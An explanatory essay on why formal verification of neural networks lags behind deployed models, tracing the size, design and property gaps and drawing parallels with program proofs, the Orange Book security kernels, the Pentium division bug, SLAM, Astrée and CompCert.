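# Why formal verification of neural networks has trailed the models in use

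## What it means to verify a neural network, and how a lag is measured

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement for every allowed input. Engineers apply it to computer chips and ordinary software. Researchers in a smaller field apply it to neural networks, the learned programs that now label photographs, steer machines and write text.

Research on formal verification mostly deals with networks far smaller than the ones people use every day. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on the field's annual contest. The smallest test network had about a hundred parameters (the learned numbers inside a network, and the usual measure of its size), and the largest had 138 million. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in the autumn of 2026,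 has 2.8 trillion, according to its download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. That is about 20,000 times as many as the largest network in the contest, and more than 200 million times as many as the network in the field's oldest benchmark, an aircraft collision-avoidance controller with 13,000 parameters.

Ratios like these are the usual evidence that verification lags behind, but they measure only part of the lag. To see which part, one needs to know what a verifier has to prove.

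### What a network computes

A neural network is a function, made of layers, that takes in numbers and outputs numbers. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds learned offsets, and applies a simple function to each result. In matrix notation, the multiplication and addition are y = Wx + b. In the networks that verifiers handle best, the simple function is usually the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The results are the next layer's inputs. The network's parameters are the entries of W and b in all the layers.

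An automatic procedure called training adjusts those entries a little at a time until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples. After training, the entries stay fixed, and the network is a long but ordinary arithmetic calculation.

This section uses an image classifier as its example. The classifier takes a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, represented as 3,072 numbers (three colour values per pixel). It gives a score to each of ten classes, such as "ship", "frog" and "truck", and the class with the highest score is its answer. A language model also computes scores from an input, but its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it gives a score to every token that could come next.

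### The verification question

To test the classifier, an engineer feeds it photographs and compares its answers with the truth, checking one input at a time. Suppose each of the 3,072 colour values in a single photograph of a truck may move up or down by one step on a scale from 0 to 255, a change no viewer would notice. The number of possible pictures has 1,466 digits, far too many to test. Even a classifier that gets a million of them right could still misclassify the next. A proof covers all of them at once because it reasons about the network's arithmetic instead of running each picture.

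Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, state the question in its standard form:

∀x ∈ X, ψ(f(x))

Verifying a neural network means proving that, for every input x in X, the condition ψ (psi) holds of the output f(x). Here f is the network with its parameters fixed, X is the set of allowed inputs, and ψ is either true or false of any given output. X and ψ together make up the specification, the precise statement of what the verifier must prove, and people have to supply both.

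For the classifier, take a photograph x₀ that shows a truck and that the network labels correctly. Let X be every picture in which no colour value differs from its value in x₀ by more than a small amount ε, and let ψ be the condition that the "truck" score is higher than the other nine. The resulting property is local robustness: the answer stays the same for all inputs within a small distance of one given input. It is the property that researchers have studied most. (Some definitions ask instead that the scores themselves move by no more than a small amount δ. The idea is the same.)

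In practice a verifier looks for a counterexample, an x in X for which ψ fails. If it finds one, anyone can check it by running the network on that input. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property, but that result is harder for an outsider to check. When two tools disagree, the competition's organisers therefore require the tool that reported a violation to produce a counterexample that works.

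A verifier can also return a third outcome, "unknown", which is why the field distinguishes soundness from completeness. A verifier is *sound* if it never declares a false property proved. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it settles every question it accepts.

A network small enough to check by hand, adapted from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, shows how a verifier can be sound without being complete. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. Its first layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and its output is z = y₁ + y₂. The property to verify is that z never exceeds 3. It holds because x₂ cancels out, leaving z = 2x₁, which is at most 2.

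A fast verifier can use bound propagation, which works through the layers and computes a guaranteed range for each value from the ranges before it. It finds that y₁ and y₂ each lie between −2 and 2, and adds these ranges to conclude that z lies between −4 and 4. This range is correct but too loose, because the calculation ignores that y₁ and y₂ depend on the same two inputs and cannot both reach 2 at once. Since 4 is more than 3, the verifier returns "unknown". It is sound because its ranges are guaranteed to contain the true values, but incomplete because it cannot settle every true property, including this one.

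A complete verifier would continue by splitting the problem into cases. If it splits the range of x₂ at zero and repeats the arithmetic on each half, z stays between −3 and 3 in both, which proves the property. This can take a long time, because each case may need splitting again, and in the worst case the number of cases grows exponentially.

Soundness is the more important of the two properties, and the competition's scoring reflects that. A verifier earns 10 points for a correct answer, gets none for "unknown", and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

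### What a certificate covers

A successful run produces a certificate, which is a proof or guaranteed bound that applies only to one frozen set of weights, one condition ψ and one set of inputs X. A certificate for the truck photograph implies nothing about any other photograph, or about the same photograph with a slightly larger ε. When researchers call a classifier robust, they are therefore usually summarizing separate verdicts on about a hundred test images.

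The f in the certificate is not exactly the program that runs. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out that verifiers work on a copy of the network translated into a common exchange format, so the theorem is about the copy, f\*, rather than f. They add that the format's official documentation defines some operations only in loose prose. Verification may also assume exact real numbers where the running program rounds. The rounding errors may be tiny for a small controller, but Kimi K3, the model from which Moonshot AI made K3.1 Pro, stores its weights in a four-bit format, so a proof that assumed exact arithmetic would apply to a noticeably different function.

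Retraining changes W and b, and therefore f. The old certificate remains true of the old weights but establishes nothing about the new ones. In the hand-sized network, suppose retraining changes the weight on x₁ in the formula for y₁ from 1 to 2.5. Then z becomes 3.5x₁, which reaches 3.5, so the property that held before is now false. The property might have remained true after a smaller change, but only a new run of the verifier could show that.

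The specification and the verifier can be reused when the weights change, but the computation has to be done again. How much that matters depends on how long the computation takes and how often the weights change. Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3 in July 2026 and K3.1 Pro in late October. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3, meaning that the company trained the finished K3 further. A certificate for K3 would have applied to the company's newest model for about three months, until K3.1 Pro came out.

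A proof that a network gives nearly the same outputs on the same inputs before and after retraining could allow some old certificates to apply to the new weights. Cordeiro and colleagues list this property, called local equivalence, among those one can try to verify. But companies retrain models to change what they do, so the equivalence will often be false on the inputs that matter most.

### Size, design and property

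"Verification lags behind" can mean three things, and they do not have to move together.

The *size gap* is the gap described in the opening comparison. The number of parameters matters because a verifier has to work through all of them, and commonly has to hold them in memory along with its own working data. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that standard tools need the weights and the matrices describing the bounds to fit on a single accelerator, the type of chip that runs neural networks. The weights of one layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units take about 4 gigabytes, and the accelerators in their experiments held 48 gigabytes. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs about 1,400 gigabytes of storage even in compressed form, according to a report on a Chinese technology news site, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026).

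Headlines about size tend to leave out its second component, the number of free inputs, which are the input values that may vary within X. The collision-avoidance network has five free inputs. One family of competition networks reaches 67 million parameters but has only two. The competition's largest network takes in 150,528 pixel values, but some of the properties set for it let only one pixel change. When there are few free inputs, a verifier can cut the input set into small pieces and handle each one, almost regardless of how large the network is, but it can't do this when there are thousands. A parameter count is therefore a poor guide to how hard a proof was unless the number of free inputs is also given.

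Language models are at the far end of this measure too. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens and a maximum input length of 1,048,576 tokens, so the number of possible full-length inputs has roughly 5.5 million digits.

The *design gap* concerns which operations a verifier can handle. For each kind of operation in a network, someone has to find simple bounds that provably contain its output and are tight enough to be useful. This is easy for multiplication by fixed weights and manageable for the ReLU, which has a single kink. It is harder for attention, which transformers (the design behind today's language models) use to weigh the parts of an input against each other. Attention multiplies computed values by other computed values, which makes the bounds loosen quickly.

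Benchmark builders often deal with this by changing the network. The vision transformers in VNN-COMP 2025 had only two or three layers. Their builders had also replaced layer normalisation, which rescales values using statistics computed for each input, with batch normalisation, which after training is a fixed multiplication and addition. Another benchmark was based on a database tool in which one network's output decides which of several other networks to run. Verifiers could not easily handle that switch, so the proposers trained one larger network to do the whole job. Proofs about these networks are valid, but they apply only to the altered versions.

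Kimi K3 has that kind of switch in nearly all of its 93 layers, where a small routing component picks 16 of 896 "experts", or blocks of parameters, for each token. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* announcement also lists a new form of attention, a new way of passing information between layers and a new activation function in place of the ReLU. Each would need its own bounds. The list also keeps changing, and 问舟 reports that three months later K3.1 Pro replaced some of the attention layers with sparse ones.

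The *property gap* is the difference between what a verifier proves and what users need. It can be small, as it is for the collision-avoidance network. The engineers who designed that system wrote down nine properties, one of which is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. A pilot would recognise that as a safety requirement, and it translates directly into ranges for five measurements and a condition on the output.

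The gap is wide for an image classifier. Its users want it to answer "truck" for every picture of a truck. To prove that it does, one would need X to be the set of all pictures of trucks. A formula for that set would itself be a truck detector, and the network was trained because nobody knew how to write one. Cordeiro and colleagues make the general point in terms of the "data manifold", the inputs that a network will meet in operation. The manifold usually has no precise mathematical definition, so researchers substitute the union of small regions around known examples. They can then prove local robustness on those regions. Local robustness is worth having, since an attacker may exploit its absence, but it falls far short of correctness. A classifier that answers "truck" to every picture is perfectly robust because its answer never changes.

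Part of the property gap comes from notation. Cordeiro and colleagues complained in January 2025 that VNN-LIB, the language in which the competition states its properties, could refer to only one network at a time and could not express conditions on a network's inner values. Matthew Daggitt, one of the paper's co-authors, announced version 2.0 of the standard on the mailing list *vnn-list* that December. A richer language helps only people who already know which property they want to state, and nobody has a ψ for a requirement such as "never gives dangerous advice".

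### Counting the lag in years

From here on, "lag" means the number of years between the release of a model or design and the first sound certificate for it. If the certificate covers only a smaller version or a weaker property, we note that.

We count the lag in years from public release. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, that could mean the announcement in late October 2026 or the publication of the weights, which TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November. The two-week difference is too small to matter here. It matters much more whether we measure the lag for a model or for a design. A certificate for a two-layer vision transformer ends the count for the transformer as a design, but not for any transformer that people actually use. We note the reductions alongside that result, which are the use of only two layers, the replacement of one normalisation step,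 and the restriction to changes of one brightness step in small pictures.

A model's lag runs from its release until there is a sound certificate for it. Probabilistic guarantees can be useful, but they do not end the lag. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, has a mode that handles large networks better but gives only probabilistic guarantees. If a model has no sound certificate, its lag is at least the time since its release.

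This measure can understate the gap, because it counts a single certificate for a single photograph as much as ten thousand. It can also make verification look worse than it is, because the lag grows even when nobody has tried to verify a larger model. The lag also differs from the ratio of sizes. If the largest models grew tenfold every two years and verifiers stayed exactly four years behind, the lag would stay at four years and the ratio at one hundred to one, while the difference in parameters would grow without limit.

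## Program proofs and changing software, 1967–1990

Once a neural network is retrained, its old certificate applies only to weights that are no longer in use. Ordinary software had the same problem decades earlier. In the 1960s computer scientists worked out how to prove theorems about programs, and by the late 1970s they were arguing about whether such proofs could be kept up to date as people changed the programs. Meanwhile, the US military spent most of two decades trying to bring computers with proven security to market, which is the closest thing to an experiment on that question.

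### A proof about a loop

A program is a list of instructions, which are neither true nor false and so can't be proved. Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, addressed this by attaching a proposition to each arrow in a program's flowchart, which must be true whenever the computer follows that arrow. The proof then consists of checking, for each instruction, that if the proposition on the way in is true, the one on the way out must be true as well.

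In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), Tony Hoare moved the idea from flowcharts to program text. He gave axioms and rules of inference for statements now written {P} Q {R} and known as Hoare triples. A triple means that if P is true before program Q runs, and Q finishes, then R is true afterwards. The precondition P and the postcondition R make up the specification, in the same roles as X and ψ in the verification question for networks.

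One of Floyd's own examples adds up the numbers a[1] to a[n]. Filliâtre, in *Program proofs from Floyd's Assigning Meanings to Programs (1967)*, restates it for Why3, a modern program verifier. In plain notation it runs:

```
i := 1
s := 0
while i ≤ n do
    s := s + a[i]
    i := i + 1
```

The precondition is that n is at least 0 and that the array has entries 1 to n. The postcondition is s = a[1] + … + a[n]. Since n could be anything, nobody can check the loop pass by pass. The proof instead needs an invariant, a statement that is true every time the computer reaches the top of the loop:

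1 ≤ i ≤ n + 1, and s = a[1] + … + a[i − 1]

The invariant is that s holds the sum of the numbers before position i. At the start, i is 1 and s is 0. No numbers come before position 1, and the sum of no numbers is 0, so the invariant holds.

Now suppose the invariant holds at the top of some pass, with i ≤ n. The pass increases i by one, so at the end s must equal a[1] + … + a[i], where i is the old value. Hoare's axiom for assignment works backwards from there. Whatever must be true of s after the line s := s + a[i] must be true of s + a[i] before it. So s + a[i] = a[1] + … + a[i] must hold before that line, and this is the invariant with a[i] added to both sides.

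The loop stops when i is greater than n. The invariant keeps i from exceeding n + 1, so i is exactly n + 1, and s is a[1] + … + a[n], as the postcondition requires. (The loop does stop, because n − i shrinks on every pass. Hoare's triple leaves that to a separate argument.)

This proof covers arrays of every length, and it is short because the programmer knows why the loop works and can state the reason as an invariant. Nobody has a comparable invariant for the weights of a typical trained network, so a verifier has to work through the arithmetic layer by layer.

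Suppose a programmer now changes one line to s := s + a[i] × a[i]. The first and last steps of the proof don't involve that line, so they still hold. The middle step fails because it would need a[i] × a[i] to equal a[i]. The programmer intended to compute a sum of squares, so the postcondition is out of date. Someone has to update the postcondition and the invariant and then redo all three steps, which takes a minute for a five-line program.

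### The 1979 objection

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that program proofs would never do for software what proofs do for mathematics. In a blunter version given at a 1977 conference, they wrote that program verification, as much of the field understood it, was "bound to fail in its primary purpose".

Their best-known argument is that mathematicians believe a theorem because colleagues have read the proof, looked for holes, found a shorter route and used the result elsewhere, and seldom because somebody has written out a complete formal derivation. This process exposes most published errors. A program verification is a long string of dull facts about array positions and special cases, and nobody will read it for pleasure or build on it, so it never goes through the process that makes mathematical proofs trustworthy. De Millo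 and colleagues pointed to Bertrand Russell, who showed that ordinary proofs can be reduced to symbols but needed three huge volumes to reach the elementary facts of arithmetic.

They also doubted the specifications. A program that sums an array has a one-line postcondition, but a payroll system or an operating system has to handle thousands of exceptions added on request. A document that states them all is about as intricate as the program and as likely to contain mistakes. The conference paper opens with a question from the logician J. Barkley Rosser to anyone offering a formal definition in place of an intuitive idea: "How do you intend to show that they are the same?"

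The third argument, which matters most for neural networks, is that real software keeps changing and lacks what De Millo and colleagues called continuity, meaning that small changes have small effects. A slightly thinner beam makes a bridge slightly weaker, but replacing ≤ with < in the summing loop silently drops the last number from the total, while another edit of the same size might do no harm. A proof of last month's version therefore provides no assurance, even partial, about this month's.

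The journal printed a batch of letters in reply, *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*. One came from Leslie Lamport, who later became known for work on systems made of many computers. In a note on that *Letter to the Editor*, Lamport credits the paper with excellent observations but objects to its choice of opponents. It set sensible engineers who ignored verification against its most naive advocates, as if no position lay between them. (Lamport adds that there were, unfortunately, quite a few naive advocates.)

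The defenders' main answer to the argument about readers is that a machine can check the proof. A proof checker tests every inference against a few fixed rules, however long the proof, and can be small enough for many people to inspect. De Millo and colleagues had tried to preempt this answer by directing their case at verifications "no matter how obtained", but the defenders have the stronger argument on this point.

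Machine checking does not answer the objection that a specification may be wrong, because a checker confirms only that the program meets the postcondition it was given. How well it answers the objection that programs change depends on how much work remains for people. After an edit, a checker can find the proof steps that no longer hold faster than a human reader could, but somebody still has to repair them.

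In the 1980s, program proofs required expensive specialists. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, quote an estimate that highly trained specialists using a proof tool called Gypsy could verify perhaps two to six lines of code per working day. The estimate was based on the Encrypted Packet Interface, a program of just over 4,000 lines and one of the few early verification projects to be completed. There were fewer than 200 such specialists in the world. Some chip makers and software firms later found verification worth the cost, and AI systems now write proofs themselves.

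### Proofs and physical machines

The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that a proof can establish only what happens on an abstract machine that obeys the axioms by definition, and that only observation can show whether a physical computer obeys them.

The proof of the summing loop treats integers as unlimited, but many real programs store them in a fixed number of bits, so a large enough total overflows. Hoare's 1969 paper discusses the limits of computer arithmetic before it proves anything. In *Retrospective*, Hoare (2009) recalls wanting axioms weak enough to suit the widely varying hardware of the time.

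One can answer Fetzer by writing axioms for 32-bit arithmetic, then for the compiler, then for the processor, but each addition only moves the unproved assumption down a layer. An attack called Rowhammer works below all these layers. Repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip can flip bits in the next row, which changes a stored value without any instruction to do so. In a statement printed in *Exploratory Investigation of Hardware-Software for Highly Assured Multilevel Security (MLS)* (Neumann, 2024), the security researcher Steven Bellovin cites Rowhammer as an example of what happens when the model of a system is incomplete. Fetzer is right that a proof cannot give certainty about the machine, but the calculations behind a bridge have the same limit, and the proof is still useful against mistakes in the program.

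### The security kernel

The US Air Force wanted proofs because time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once, put top-secret files in the same memory as programs written by people without the clearance to see them. MacKenzie and Pottinger recount that "tiger teams" hired to break into such systems always seemed to succeed, even after expensive repairs. In 1972 a panel under the consultant James Anderson estimated that the lack of a secure shared system was costing the Air Force $100 million a year.

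The panel recommended building a security kernel, a small program at the base of the operating system that checks every request for data. If the kernel was correct, bugs in the rest of the operating system could not break security. A kernel also looked small enough to prove correct. An early demonstration version had about 1,000 instructions.

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, of the research contractor Mitre, developed a model that gave verifiers a security property to prove. It has two main rules. Users may not read files above their clearance, and a program that is reading classified files may not write to less classified ones. The second rule is meant to stop Trojan horses, programs that do their advertised job while secretly copying classified data to an open file. Bell and LaPadula used the same reasoning as a loop invariant, applied to a whole computer, to prove that a system stays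 secure if it starts out secure and every step obeys the rules.

The model fitted real computers badly. Software that manages a shared printer queue has to handle documents of every classification, so it has to break the second rule. Designers had to exempt it and show separately that the exemption was justified. Information also leaked by routes outside the model. If opening a file for reading stops everyone else from writing to it, a top-secret program can signal to an uncleared one by opening and closing an unclassified file in a pattern, which the uncleared program detects by trying to write to the file. In 1985 John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory described "System Z", which answers any request by downgrading everything it holds to the lowest classification. McLean claimed that Bell and LaPadula's theorem could be proved for this system too. Specialists dispute whether that refutes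 the model, but System Z is similar to a classifier that answers "truck" to every picture and is therefore perfectly robust.

Proving code against the model went slowly. The research institute SRI began its Provably Secure Operating System in 1973 and produced a 400-page formal specification. In its report seven years later, SRI suggested that the initials might stand for "potentially secure operating system". A team at the University of California, Los Angeles, verified 35 to 40 percent of a kernel and stopped. In early projects at the System Development Corporation, which worked on a secure military network called Autodin II, one team wrote the specification while another wrote the program. The programmers finished first, and the specifiers ended up deriving the specification from the code.

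### What A1 demanded

In 1983 the Department of Defense published the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book for the color of its cover. It sorted products into classes from D (minimal protection) to A1. For A1, a vendor had to write a formal specification of the kernel and show, with a government-approved proof tool, that the specification was consistent with a security model. The vendor did not have to prove that the code matched the specification. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) records that drafts had included a higher class, A2, which would have required proof down to the source code. The published version reduced A2 to a speculative section on what might lie "beyond A1".

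Robert Boyer and J Moore, who had built one of the leading theorem provers, called the result a "travesty of mathematical proof", because a verified design is no reason to trust the program that runs. Peter Neumann of SRI, a leading practitioner of verification, defended it, but in doing so he accepted two of the three arguments from 1979. He said that by the time an evaluator finishes with a system, the vendor is three or four versions ahead, so proving everything from the hardware up is hopeless. He thought proofs were more useful for finding flaws in the design, since a proof about code is worthless if the specification is wrong.

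The arithmetic supported Neumann. The kernel that Digital Equipment Corporation later built for its VAX computers had almost 50,000 executable statements. At two to six lines a day, counting each statement as one line, proving its code would have taken roughly 40 to 110 person-years, and an edit could have undone part of the work.

Even design proofs were rare. Lipner counted 76 Orange Book evaluations from 1984 to 1998, including repeat evaluations of the same products, and only four were at A1, the level that required design proofs.

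### Why Digital cancelled its kernel

Digital's project, the VAX VMM Security Kernel, was a virtual machine monitor, which let several operating systems share one computer while keeping them apart. Digital conceived it in 1981 and had a research prototype running by 1984. The development machine sat in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory, cut off from the company's network. Full field testing at outside sites began in late 1989 and went well, and the people involved were confident the kernel could earn an A1 rating. Digital cancelled the project in 1990 without putting the kernel on sale.

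MacKenzie and Pottinger draw on a 1991 retrospective by Paul Karger and four other designers, and on the explanation of Steven Lipner, the manager responsible for the decision. Lipner's reason was that "there was not a sufficient market". US export controls on the top two classes, B3 and A1, would probably have blocked many sales, even to close NATO allies. The product's intended hardware was also near the end of its life and slow for the price. To save time, the team had left out support for Ethernet, which was becoming the standard way to connect computers, and potential customers complained. By 1990 many of them had moved from time-sharing to workstations. Some of the team disagreed with Lipner and thought there were enough buyers.

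Slow assurance accounts for part of this. Eight years passed between conception and field test, and a government evaluation would have added more time. Blacker, a set of network security devices, spent five years in evaluation before it received its A1 rating in 1991. But the proof itself cannot have delayed the field test, because the team never completed the formal specification. Much of the time must have gone into design, coding and the controlled conditions that high assurance required, though the published accounts do not give a breakdown.

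Honeywell's SCOMP did reach the market. It received the first A1 rating in 1985, but sold fewer than 30 units and never broke even. When Honeywell planned a version for newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would bring at most 5 percent more customers than a B3 rating, and the company dropped the formal work. A1 systems have the same security functions as B3 systems, and the export rules covered both, so the estimate roughly measures how much the proof alone mattered to buyers. It is one company's guess, but the company made it after its experience with a finished, rated product.

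So demand was weak even for systems whose security had been assured. Export rules shrank the market further, but they cannot explain why American agencies did not buy. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe agencies that asked for strong security in their requests for proposals and then waived it. They see a vicious circle in which evaluation made products late and expensive, buyers chose newer and less secure ones, and the small market raised prices again. Faster proofs would have weakened this circle, but they would not have made people want the products if Lipner's later account is right. In a statement printed in Neumann's report, he blames the security model. Someone replying to a classified message with an unclassified note had to go through an awkward procedure to declassify the reply, and cheap personal computers made it easier to give each user several machines. Companies outside the military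 did not sort their information by clearance.

The model also did not cover attacks that people were starting to worry about. After the Internet Worm of 1988, a program that spread itself across thousands of computers, Bellovin reread the Orange Book and concluded that nothing in it would have stopped the worm.

Lipner believes that the kernel's code and detailed design documents are long gone. He most values the work's strict layering, in which each part of the system depends only on the parts beneath it. Microsoft restructured Windows in the same way in the late 2000s, and the layers made later versions easier to build and test. Lipner thinks Microsoft probably did this after a pointer from him.

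## Where formal methods took hold in industry, 1994–2018

In 1996 Tony Hoare, whose triples had helped found program proof, published *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* Twenty years earlier, researchers had expected unreliable components to limit how large programs could grow. Professional programmers left between one and ten errors in every thousand lines, and any of them could in principle bring down a whole system. Yet by the mid-1990s telephone exchanges ran on tens of millions of lines of code and kept working through thousands of updates a year. Hoare cites a count of several thousand deaths reliably attributed to dependence on computers, and software errors explained only about ten of them.

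Hoare answered that programmers had adopted the habits of other engineers. They reviewed designs before writing code, tested the code thoroughly, corrected products already in use, and added redundant checks and quick restarts. Proof played only a small direct part, but research on it had helped indirectly by giving programmers a reason to trust structured programming and automatic type checking, which they by then used every day.

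Surprisingly, fixing errors one at a time worked. Hoare compares errors to two populations of mosquitoes, one that bites at once and one that hardly ever bites. People use even very general programs in much the same ways, so the first tests and the first customers run into most of the errors that matter. Suppose customers then report a hundred new errors a year, each so rare that it would not recur for five thousand years. The code must contain about half a million such errors, and fixing every reported one would take a thousand years to cut the error rate by a fifth, so after a certain point it is better to leave them unfixed.

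This reasoning assumes that late corrections are inexpensive and that nobody is deliberately looking for the rare errors. Several of the industrial successes of formal methods came where one of those assumptions was false.

### Division on the Pentium

Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993, used a version of long division in base 4. At each step the chip looked up the next digit of the answer (−2, −1, 0, 1 or 2) in a table, subtracted that multiple of the divisor d from the remainder p, and multiplied the result by 4. Negative digits let a later step correct for a digit that was slightly too large.

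Like the summing loop in Floyd's example, the method depends on a loop invariant. The ratio p/d must stay between −8/3 and 8/3. If p/d is 2.5, the correct digit is 2, which leaves 0.5, and multiplying by 4 gives 2, within the limits. But five of the table's 2,048 cells held 0 where they should have held 2. With a digit of 0, a ratio of 2.5 becomes 10, and later digits cannot correct the error.

Only about one in 9 billion random divisions on Intel's Pentium chip used a faulty entry in its lookup table, according to *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), a study of the chip's circuitry. Intel's own testers found the fault in May 1994 and thought it trivial, and Thomas Nicely, a number theorist, ran into it that October. Intel calculated that a typical user would meet the error once in 27,000 years, but it could not correct chips it had already sold. After weeks of bad publicity, the company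 offered to replace them all, which cost it $475 million.

Intel blamed a script that had dropped entries while copying the table. The transistor pattern points to a mathematical mistake instead, because the 16 missing cells lie along a boundary that someone had drawn in the wrong place. Eleven of those omissions were harmless. Robert Colwell, the architect of a later Intel chip, recalled that engineers had shrunk the table after relying on a faulty proof. *Intel's $475 million error* gives good reasons to doubt that story, since the older table Colwell described never existed. Whichever account is right, a machine check of the invariant against the finished table would have exposed the fault.

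Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021), two Intel engineers, date the company's focus on proofs about arithmetic circuits to this episode. At first Intel used proof in addition to full testing, and it seemed to offer poor value. Testing found most of the bugs first and was credited with finding them, and proving one part of a design did not reduce the testing needed for the rest.

Intel used formal verification to replace most of the testing of one large component of its Core i7 processor, the execution cluster, which carries out the computation for more than 2,700 kinds of microinstruction. Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues described the result in 2009 in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine*. An instruction that takes two 80-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs, so testing can cover almost none of them. The team mainly used symbolic simulation, which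 feeds a model of the circuit with variables in place of zeros and ones. One run yields formulas for the outputs that cover every input.

The work took about twenty person-years, roughly the same as or slightly more than a testing team would have needed for a component of this size. Three bugs reached the first physical chips, the fewest for any cluster of the design, and ordinary full-chip tests caught two others that the proofs had missed. Kaivola and colleagues attribute three of the five bugs to incorrect specifications and two to proofs that the team had not finished in time.

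Designers kept changing the circuit while the team verified it, and the team reran a selection of the proofs every night and all of them every week. But the meaning of the instructions stayed fixed, because a new Intel chip has to run old programs and its arithmetic has to follow a standard published in 1985. The team could also reuse code and proof strategies from earlier processors. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had argued that proofs could not keep up with changes to software. Intel's proofs kept up because a computer did most of the re-proving and because the changes seldom altered what the team had to prove.

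### Microsoft's drivers

A device driver is a program that lets an operating system use a piece of hardware. Companies other than Microsoft write many of the drivers for Windows, but all drivers call the same set of Windows functions and must follow the rules for using them. For instance, a driver that acquires a lock must release it before acquiring it again. SLAM checks such rules on every path through a driver's code. *SLAM and Static Driver Verifier* (Ball, Cook and colleagues, 2004) traces SLAM to a Microsoft research project begun in early 2000.

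SLAM keeps the analysis small by discarding almost everything the driver computes. Suppose a driver acquires a lock if x is greater than 0, does some work that leaves x unchanged, and then releases the lock if x is greater than 0. SLAM first reduces this to a program that records only whether the driver holds the lock, and lets each test of x go either way. The reduced program could therefore skip the first step and release a lock it never acquired. SLAM checks this path against the original code and finds it impossible, because x would have to be both greater than 0 and not. It then changes the reduced program to also record whether x is greater than 0, repeats the analysis, and proves that the driver never releases a lock it doesn't hold.

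Static Driver Verifier, which Microsoft built around SLAM, needed only the driver's build instructions from a developer. In one run on 100 drivers, the largest about 30,000 lines long, it checked 80 rules in about 30 hours on an eight-core machine and gave a definite answer in over 97 percent of cases. *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* reports that Microsoft ran it on its own Windows 7 drivers after every other tool and still found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers.

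Writing the rules took the most work, but a single rule applied to thousands of drivers. Early on, a senior manager complained, "It takes a Ph.D. to develop API rules." (An API is the set of functions that one program offers to others.) Later, software engineers and summer interns wrote most of the new rules. When Microsoft designed a new driver interface, it wrote the rules at the same time, and the designers tried to rework any part whose rule was awkward to express.

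A pass from SLAM meant only that the driver obeyed the listed rules, given a simplified, handwritten model of the rest of Windows. The driver might still send the wrong data to the printer. SLAM also could not handle programs of several hundred thousand lines, or properties that depend on complicated structures in memory.

### Airbus flight controls

Researchers at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris began developing Astrée in November 2001. The analyser proves that a C program has no run-time errors, such as dividing by zero or reading past the end of an array. It works much like bound propagation, but on a program's variables instead of a network's layers. By November 2003 it had proved the Airbus A340's main flight-control program, 132,000 lines long, free of such errors in an hour and twenty minutes on an ordinary computer, according to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static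 Analyzer*.

Ranges that are too loose produce false alarms. Airbus wanted none, because its engineers had to investigate each one by hand. In *Astrée*, Delmas and Souyris describe how they reached zero on a flight-control program of about 200,000 lines. The first run produced 467 alarms, many of them from one small routine that Astrée handled badly. For an input between about −5,000 and 6,700, Astrée computed an output range some 200 times as wide, and passing through the routine again widened it further. Airbus engineers could not fix this, so the Astrée team added a new setting, after which 327 alarms remained.

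Many of those alarms came from a function that divides by the difference between two neighbouring entries in a table. Neighbouring entries always differed by more than 1, but Astrée had computed a single range for all positions, which discarded the information about which entries were neighbours. The engineers split the problem into cases, as in the hand-sized network, by telling Astrée to treat each position separately. This left 11 alarms, which further work eliminated. Each full analysis took about six hours.

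Astrée could be this precise because its makers built it for one family of programs. Airbus generated most of the code automatically from diagrams, as a single endless loop that reads sensors, computes and writes outputs. The code used no recursion and did not allocate extra memory while running. This simple structure mattered more than the length of the program. Cousot, one of Astrée's creators, reports that the flight-control code had 130,000 lines for the first version of the A340 and a million for the A380 (Cousot, 2007). Airbus was using Astrée on the A380's code by the end of 2004, before the aircraft first flew.

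However, Delmas and Souyris warn that any change to a program may bring back more false alarms than engineers can deal with, and that the toolmaker must then adapt the analyser.

### A compiler proved once

A proof about C code is of little use if the compiler mistranslates the code into machine instructions. Xavier Leroy of the French research institute INRIA therefore wrote a compiler, CompCert, together with a proof that its output behaves as the source program allows. *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* covers translation from a large subset of C to PowerPC assembly language. The proof assistant Coq checks the whole proof.

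Leroy's *Verifying a compiler* (2011) put the effort at 50,000 lines of Coq and four person-years. By 2018 it had grown to about 100,000 lines and six person-years, according to the Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers*. The theorem covers every program compiled with that version. Programs can change daily without affecting the proof, because it concerns only the C language and the processor's instructions, which change slowly.

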